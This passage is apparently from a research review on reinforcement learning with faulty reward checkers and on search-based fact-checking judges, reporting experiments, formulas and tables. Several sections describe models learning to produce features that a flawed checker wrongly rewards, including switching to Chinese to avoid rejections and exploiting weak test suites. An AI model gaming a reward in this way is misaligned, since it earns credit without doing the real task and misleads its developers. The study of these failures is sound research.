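Some models improve even when *J* is zero. Random rewards raised the score of a Qwen model specialised in maths by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi say researchers still disagree about the cause. A detail of the training algorithm may have strengthened useful habits that the Qwen model already had. The model may also have seen the test before, since it could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60%. Whatever the cause, a higher score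 on an old test doesn't prove that the reward carried any information.

The prediction of full recovery also fails if training penalises the model for moving away from its original version, as Binary RAR's training did. The model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller *J* puts that point closer to the original model, and further training doesn't move it.

### Errors with a pattern

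In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) use "systematic" for errors that depend on how a model writes its answer. Unlike random errors, which a model can't learn to cause, systematic errors can become more or less common during training as the model learns to produce or avoid them.

The researchers used sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for up to 500 steps, with four answers per question. With an exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

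Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives did too, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives did more damage. Some checkers accepted any answer whose wording had a certain feature, even if the sum was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% with a checker that accepted one such feature, and 0.6% with a checker that accepted another.

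Accuracy stops rising, or plateaus, when the model puts the feature in nearly every answer. All four answers to a question then earn the same reward, so the algorithm can't tell which is better. Accuracy collapses when the feature comes with a habit that makes the answers wrong, because training reinforces the habit too. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage:

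$$C = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} A^*_i$$

*S* is the set of answers that contain the feature. *A*\*<sub>*i*</sub> is how far above or below its question's average answer *i* would score if the checker were exact. Accuracy tends to collapse if the feature is common at the start and *C* is negative, and to plateau if *C* is positive. Rare features with a negative *C* usually fade before they affect accuracy much.

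A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training against it will work. One checker accepted answers close to the correct number, and the model's accuracy plateaued during training. The researchers then changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training against it produced worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently high or low estimates.

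When the researchers used an exact checker on one training step in ten, most of the models that would have plateaued were only delayed. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct sums.

Gupta and Joshi found similar results with checkers whose errors had not been introduced deliberately. In one experiment with an AI judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed. A weak model may avoid collapse because it never writes the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Overall accuracy still matters to some extent. In another study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

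### Test suites that accept the same wrong programs

A weak test suite also makes systematic errors, since it accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and how to judge it before collecting the results.

Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 tasks from MBPP. For one version, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task. For the other, it came only from extended tests, about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with the same settings and amount of computing. Zhang then used extended tests to score both versions on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

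Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extended ones. On the new tasks, the version trained with the extended tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The weak original tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably affecting ability. But training raised accuracy by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a difference near 0.74 points would still be a large part of the gain.

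The model did not seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed steady throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. That share also did not grow when Zhang trained two other models for 800 steps, although the check on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

This differs sharply from the collapses in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that each mistake here was rewarded on only one task, while their planted features were rewarded on every question. The wrong programs also competed with correct ones that earned the same reward. Larger models or longer training might still produce a habit that works across many weak test suites.

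A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce false rewards. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded in training. On the tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all the false positives. Some of the programs counted as false positives, however, reflect mistakes in the extended tests.

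### Testing a checker before training

Zhang's check requires a second, stricter test suite. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes building stricter checkers for maths answers, code and tool calls.

A developer starts with tasks whose answers are known and alters the answers to make correct and incorrect variants. The checker under test and a stricter one both judge every variant. The developer looks at the wrong answers that only the checker under test accepts to see what to fix, then repeats the test with new variants.

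Ray's deliberately faulty maths checker accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers cut it to zero. The zero rate was measured only on the generated cases, and a checker written with those cases in mind should do well on them.

A checker can also have a low false-positive rate because it can't read many of the answers. Math-Verify, a widely used checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten stated the right value without the required marking, so other developers might call them correct. A stricter program accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, while Math-Verify could read 90. A third program accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. The developer therefore needs to count unreadable answers separately.

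Ray used simple search programs that chose among ready-made maths answers, rather than training a language model. The programs reached an average reward of 0.97 from the faulty checker, though only 15% of their answers were correct. This shows that a program can find such faults through repeated feedback, but not how often a language model would.

A test of the checker before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training.

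### A knowledge graph as a hint or a rule

The damage from a wrong reference also depends on how training uses it. Syed (2026) studied this in *The Mechanism Matters*, using small grid worlds where a software agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent earns a reward only when it finishes. It also receives guidance from a knowledge graph with triples such as (key, opens, door), some of which Syed corrupted.

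One method, called reward shaping, uses the graph as a hint. It pays the agent a bonus for each move from a state *s* to the next state *s*′:

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Φ scores the agent's progress according to the graph, for example by adding a point for holding the key. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the agent drops the key, it loses roughly what it gained. Over a whole attempt of *T* moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

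$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The last step holds because Syed sets Φ to zero at the end. The total then depends only on where the agent started, which is the same for every strategy. So the best strategy stays the best even if the graph is wrong.

The other method uses the graph to block any pick-up or opening action that the graph doesn't support for the object in front of the agent. If a corrupted triple contains something else in place of the key, the agent may be unable to pick up the key, and then no strategy can reach the goal.

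The table gives the area under the learning curve in one of these worlds, averaged over 15 runs. Higher values mean the agent learned to solve the task sooner or more reliably.

| Use of the graph | Correct graph | Corrupted graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hint (reward shaping) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Rule (blocked actions) | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| No graph | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The rule worked best with a correct graph and made the task unsolvable with a corrupted one. In a separate test with random moves, the corrupted graph blocked fewer actions overall than the correct one, but it blocked 81.6% of the chances to take an essential action.

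The mathematical guarantee covers the best strategy but not how easily an agent finds it. With a simpler learning algorithm, agents solved the task 53% of the time without shaping and almost never with it, even though the graph was correct. Syed also tried a medical graph on sepsis treatment records and found no clear effect.

The guarantee doesn't cover most rewards based on checked facts, because their bonuses don't cancel out. Kansal and Jha's path reward, for example, depends on which of the graph's entities appear in the reasoning, so a mistake in the graph can change which answer gets the highest reward.

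### What carries over to the four sources

None of these experiments trained a language model against a stale table or a search that misses documents. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Applying these results to the four sources is therefore an inference.

Random search failures fit the *J* formula well. Suppose again that a search has a fixed probability, here *c*, of finding the evidence that settles a claim, and that the judge never misreads that evidence. Requiring support then gives a *p* of 0 and an *n* of 1 − *c*, while rejecting only contradicted claims gives a *p* of 1 − *c* and an *n* of 0. *J* equals *c* in both cases, so by this measure the two silence rules are equally good for single claims. Rad and colleagues' code experiment gives a slight reason to prefer requiring support, since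 false negatives did less harm than false positives there.

Real retrieval misses are unlikely to be random, because a collection that lacks documents on a topic will fail on that topic repeatedly. If the evaluator requires support, the model gets no reward for true claims about the topic. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model at best plateaus on a subject where the checker rejects everything. If the evaluator rejects only claims that the documents contradict, a model that can choose what to write about may learn to add more invented details on that topic.

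A stale table also makes the same error every time, and its average error rate can look harmless. Suppose a chatbot tells customers whether the shop has refunded their orders, and the shop has refunded 10% of these orders since the last nightly load. If the evaluator treats a missing row as proof that there was no refund, it rejects every true claim that one of these recent refunds was made and accepts every false denial. Both error rates are then 1 for those orders, and *J* is −1. If the evaluator makes no errors on the other 90% of orders and the chatbot's mistakes are spread evenly, both overall error rates are 0.1 and *J* is 0.8. Training would improve the chatbot's answers about most orders while teaching it to deny recent refunds. An evaluator that gave the claim and the denial the same neutral score when the row was missing would at least not reward the denial.

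Isolated mistakes in Wikipedia are probably more like the weak test suites, since each affects only a few questions. In the closest experiment, Zhu and Kang replaced correct maths answers with the model's own wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A correction based on the true error rate did not help.

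A faulty tool may be more dangerous, because training can then reward the same mistake on many questions. If the shop's calculator always applies 19% tax, a model earns full reward for using that rate on every product, including those taxed at 7%. Developers could look for such cases before training by measuring errors separately for each topic, product type and period, since an overall average may hide them.

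## Missing evidence and misjudged evidence, August to November 2026

Suppose an evaluator rejects the shop chatbot's correct claim that customers have 30 days to return goods. Its search may have found only the delivery page, so its judge never saw the rule. Or the judge may have misread the returns page. A better search would fix the first problem but not the second, and an accuracy figure counts both as the same error.

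A paper from August 2026 describes a judge that searches only when its confidence is low. A November paper traces evidence through a fact-checking system to find where it gets lost.

### A judge that searches when it is unsure

The judge built by Badshah and colleagues decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is true or false. The researchers calculate its uncertainty from *p*, the probability it gives to the verdict "true":

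$$U = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln(1-p)$$

*U* is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. It falls to 0.20 when *p* is 0.95 and to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99. If *U* is at or below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict from memory. Otherwise it searches for the question, shows the judge the top three results and measures *U* again. It accepts the new verdict if *U* is at or below a second threshold, and abstains if it isn't.

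To set the thresholds, the researchers run the judge with and without search on questions with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *w*. The observed error rate *w*/*m* may be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit for the true rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of *R* that solves:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w} \binom{m}{k} R^k (1-R)^{m-k} = 0.05$$

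The left side is the probability of seeing at most *w* errors if the true error rate is *R*. With 10 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, the bound is about 16.4%. With 100 errors in 1,000, it is about 11.7%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. The system then picks the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound within a limit the developer chooses, such as 20%.

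For thresholds fixed in advance, the true error rate will exceed the bound in at most 5% of calibrations. This assumes that the calibration questions are independent random draws from the same kind of questions the judge will see later. The judge, the model it grades and the quality of the search results must also stay the same.

However, the system chooses its thresholds by trying every pair on the calibration data instead of fixing them in advance, and one of many pairs can look good by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs. Only this version has a proof that covers the thresholds the system selects.

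In the table, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model judges its own answers. The last three columns show the share of verdicts the system accepted with an error limit of 20%.

| Question set | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Accepted, memory only | Accepted, search allowed | Accepted, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
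| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Average error rates stayed within the chosen limit in all the researchers' tests, even with the simpler calibration. But a 20% limit allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. With a 5% limit, this judge accepted only 12% of verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none on the other datasets.

Evidence also explains less of the increase in accepted verdicts than the paper suggests. As a control, the researchers used the prompt for judging with search results but left the results out. On HotpotQA, the system accepted 57% of verdicts this way, compared with 5% from memory alone and 74% with real results. So most of the increase came from making a second attempt with a different prompt. The paper's text says that no version without evidence got above 7%, which contradicts its table.

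The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. A small language model produced them by comparing answers with the answer keys, and the keys for TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain outdated answers, so a judge that finds the current answer could be marked wrong. Because the limit applies to the average, the judge could still be wrong half the time on a rare topic.

The researchers repeated the searches for two of the question sets three months later. More than half of the results had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits. Trivia answers rarely change, so this test is weak evidence about sources that change more often, such as a shop's return policy.

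Searching made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the results conflicted or were only partly relevant. Some verdicts were still wrong after the search, sometimes when the results lacked the answer and sometimes even when they contained it. Badshah and colleagues describe both kinds of error but don't count them.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) counted these errors in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* Their system at the University of Ostrava searches for evidence and selects up to eight passages for the judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The judge gives a verdict and marks which passages support or refute the claim. A program then checks this reply against validation rules. The researchers saved the passages, the judge's verdict and the final verdict.

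They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose claims people wrote to fool fact-checking systems, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The system checked every claim against two collections:

- **Small stores** contain almost nothing except the evidence that annotators recorded. There are 46 passages for the FEVER claims, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim.
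- **Full collections** contain 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

Finding evidence in the small stores is easy by design, so most errors there must arise after the search. Annotators recorded evidence for 228 of the claims. The other 65 are Wikipedia claims whose correct label is "not enough information". A single hybrid search, which matches by both words and meaning, gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228.

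The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of those 78 claims, 62 had recorded evidence, and the judge had all of that evidence for 56 of them. On AVeriTeC, the system's accuracy was 65%, slightly below the 66% it would have got by labeling every claim refuted.

### Who decided that evidence was lacking

The most common error was answering "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened with 34 claims, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it reached a different verdict, which a validation rule then replaced with "not enough information".

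There are four rules:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A "supported" verdict also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- A verdict of "conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

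| Why the final answer was "not enough information" | Claims |
|---|---|
| Judge wanted a more explicit statement or found the wording unclear | 7 |
| Judge did not accept a satirical or fabricated origin as refuting the claim | 4 |
| Judge did not do a calculation or make an evaluation | 4 |
| Rule found that the verdict contradicted the judge's own marks on the passages | 5 |
| Rule found no passage marked to match a correct verdict | 3 |
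| Rule on reporting words blocked the verdict | 8 |
| Rule found no adequate passages on both sides of a conflict | 2 |

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge had a passage saying that it does. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the judge's marks would have given the right answer.

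The rule on reporting words did the most damage. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared". It was also triggered by "states" in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", where the word is a noun, not a verb.

Only 10 of the 18 overturned verdicts had been correct, so switching off the rules would have fixed 10 of the 33 errors. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed 10 correct verdicts, turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions, and replaced nine wrong ones with other wrong verdicts. The net loss came from AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts dropped from 71 to 65. The rules may still be worth having if readers need a supporting passage for every verdict.

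Some of the judge's abstentions look reasonable. One claim calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, and the evidence describes it as science fiction. The reference label is "refuted", but a film can belong to both genres. Abstaining was the better answer under the rule FEVER set for cases like Shakira's citizenship.

The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts comes directly from the saved replies. The more specific reasons in the table are less certain, because the AI model Claude proposed them and nobody validated them independently.

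### Ten judges with the same passages

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models identical passages for all 293 claims. This test used an earlier version of the judge's prompt and left out the rule on reporting words, so its results aren't directly comparable with those above. The fifth column shows how many of the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" ended as "not enough information". The last column shows how many correct verdicts the rules added or removed overall.

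| Judge (billions of parameters) | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Ended as "not enough information" | Effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27) | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (122) | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24) | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 | −7 |
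| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30) | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 | 0 |
| Phi 4 (14) | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 | +3 |
| gpt-oss (20) | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer (30) | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 | −15 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32) | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 | −5 |

The smallest model had the fewest of these abstentions, so they aren't just a weakness of small models. The judges produced 391 of the 476 abstentions, and the rules produced 85. Many were on the same claims, and at least seven judges ended at "not enough information" on 26 claims. The researchers didn't check whether the passages in this test contained complete evidence, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

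The Labor Day mistake was also common. Eight of the ten judges sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted all their confident marks on the passages. This happened 27 times, and the marks supported the correct label in 19 of those cases.

The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts for seven judges, but the size of the loss varied widely. Muse Glimmer often labelled a claim "supported" but rated the evidence as covering too little of it, so the coverage rule alone overturned 15 of its verdicts. Developers who change the judge therefore need to retest the rules.

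### What changed with the full collections

With the full collections, the accuracy of a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The researchers traced each error on a claim with recorded evidence to the first point at which some of that evidence was missing:

| Where the error first appears | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
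| In the collection, but the search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not among the passages selected for the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Software failure or unusable reply | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had complete evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The table shows where the recorded evidence went missing, but not whether its absence caused the error. The judge could have reached the right verdict from other passages. For 60 AVeriTeC claims, the archive lacked at least one web page that the annotators had cited, yet the system still got 23 of those claims right. The judge might also have misjudged a missing page if it had received one.

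Absent pages do not appear to have been the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 38.3% on the 60 claims with absent pages, and fell further, from 66.7% to 33.3%, on the 39 claims whose archives contained every cited page. Searching was still part of the problem for those 39, since the judge received passages from all the cited pages for only six of them.

The drop from 56 to 20 in the table doesn't mean that judging improved, because each error counts only at the first gap. A claim that the judge would have got wrong anyway moves to an earlier row if some of its evidence is missing. For AVeriTeC, "complete evidence" also means all the annotators' answers in the small stores, but at least one passage from every cited page in the full collections, and that passage may not be the relevant one. The annotators also wrote their answers knowing the verdict, so the small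 stores give the judge clearer evidence as well as less clutter. To establish the cause, researchers would have to add the missing passage to what the judge read, change nothing else, and see whether the verdict changed.

The Wikipedia results are even stronger evidence that the search was not to blame. On the 128 Wikipedia claims with recorded evidence, the system got 101 right with either collection. Nearly all of the loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", which the table leaves out. The system got 49 of these right with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia.

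For 39 of the 65, the small store contained nothing about the subject, so abstaining was easy. Wikipedia does have pages on these subjects, and the judge usually reached a definite verdict after reading them. It may have read too much into loosely related passages. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research on question answering in which large models often gave wrong answers when the evidence was insufficient, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. The Ostrava judge may have made both kinds of error. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since FEVER's annotators are known to have missed usable evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the new verdicts, so their data can't show whether the judge or the labels were wrong.

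### Did searching again help?

Some claims, such as the one about returning an ear thermometer, clearly need a second search. The researchers tried several ways of searching again:

- The **gate** shows the model the passages, asks whether they are enough, and searches for whatever it says is missing.
- The **question ledger** has the model write up to three questions, searches for each one, and follows up on those still open.
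- The **tool agent** chooses its own searches, up to six per claim, and decides which passages to read and pass on.

| Method | FEVER, small / full | FEVER 2.0, small / full | AVeriTeC, small / full | Model calls per claim, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0% / 62.0% | 74.2% / 57.0% | 65.0% / 36.0% | About 1 |
| Gate | 81.0% / 65.0% | 68.8% / 55.9% | 65.0% / 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81.0% / 63.0% | 69.9% / 57.0% | 64.0% / 37.0% | 4.6 |
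| Tool agent | 80.0% / 66.0% | 66.7% / 51.6% | 65.0% / 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

Almost nothing was left to find in the small stores. A fourth method, which put the answer to one question into the next query, lost 14 to 23 points there, largely because the model often failed to give usable replies. The researchers didn't run it on the full collections.

The full collections were a fairer test. A single search had failed to retrieve complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, although Wikipedia contained it. The question ledger changed what the judge read for about four claims in five, but it corrected only 18 wrong verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. The tool agent corrected 26 and made 21 wrong. It delivered complete evidence for fewer claims than a single search did, partly because it didn't pass on some of the evidence it found.

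Even the agent's 6-point lead over a single search on AVeriTeC could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 3 points worse to 15 points better.

The judge's inconsistency makes small differences even harder to interpret. The researchers ran the single search twice, with settings that should have made the model give the same reply to the same input. In the small stores, all 293 requests to the judge were identical in both runs, but 20 verdicts changed. In the full collections, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed. Between the two runs, accuracy in the full collections rose by 4 points on FEVER and 2 on AVeriTeC, and fell by 5 on FEVER 2.0, although the method stayed the same.

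The server may have reused stored calculations from earlier requests, but the researchers haven't confirmed this. They repeated the full-collection test with one copy of the model loaded throughout, which removed most of the variation. In that test, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. It gained 1 to 4 points but used more than twice as many model calls. The agent was 6 points ahead on FEVER, 3 behind on FEVER 2.0 and 7 ahead on AVeriTeC, but all three differences could still be due to chance. None of the methods came close to recovering the accuracy lost with the full collections.

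The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so they compared the agent with a single search on 714 Wikipedia claims they had not used before. The single search got 55.7% right. The agent got 54.2% right and made about nine model calls per claim. The interval for the difference runs from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better for the agent, so a large benefit on Wikipedia claims is unlikely. The researchers did not run a similar follow-up on AVeriTeC, where the agent had looked most promising.

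The study is a preprint and tested the search methods with only one small model. A stronger model might write better queries and pass on more of what it finds. With about 100 claims per dataset, the comparison could also have missed real gains of several points. The study is therefore much better evidence about where this system fails than about repeated searching in general.

### Why other studies find that search helps

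*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested web search on political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact and on FEVER 2.0, with no limit on the number of searches. The table gives F1 scores, which average the results for true and false claims so that the more common kind doesn't dominate.

| Model | PolitiFact, no search | PolitiFact, search | FEVER 2.0, no search | FEVER 2.0, search |
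|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 58.9% | 71.7% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

An earlier version of GPT-4 gained 20.5 points on the political claims, but it was tested on only 100 of them. Tian and colleagues suggest that search didn't help with FEVER 2.0 because its facts come from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training. The political claims required information from many news sites.

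These results don't contradict the Ostrava study. Tian and colleagues, like Badshah and colleagues, compared search with no search, while Pavlíček and colleagues compared several searches with one. A first search can be very useful even if a second adds little.

The choice of source also mattered. On the political claims, GPT-3.5 scored about 50% when it searched Wikipedia, worse than with no search, and 60.3% when it searched the web with PolitiFact blocked. Without the block, a search could find PolitiFact's published fact-check of the same claim. In a test with a different search engine, blocking PolitiFact lowered GPT-4's score from 70.3% to 66.9%, still well above its score without search.

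*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also found that better evidence helped. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the annotators' evidence replaced the passages that systems had retrieved. But on social media posts about climate change, language models were less accurate with retrieved passages than with the claim alone. More searching would help such a system only if it found better passages.

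The model's skill at searching may explain some of the remaining difference. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, Vicuna, a weaker model with 13 billion parameters, did no better with search than without it. They suspect that stronger models write better queries. The Ostrava search methods all used a 9-billion-parameter model.

*Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) most directly challenges the Ostrava result. It describes a system that writes each question after answering the earlier ones. Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledge that this system did better that way than when it wrote all its questions at once. It searched the open web, where a follow-up question can lead to a page that nobody collected in advance. The Ostrava system could search only its archives, which lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 AVeriTeC claims that had any.

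*FIRE* (2024) presents a fact-checking system that searches again only when the model is uncertain. It was slightly more accurate than earlier systems and cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average.
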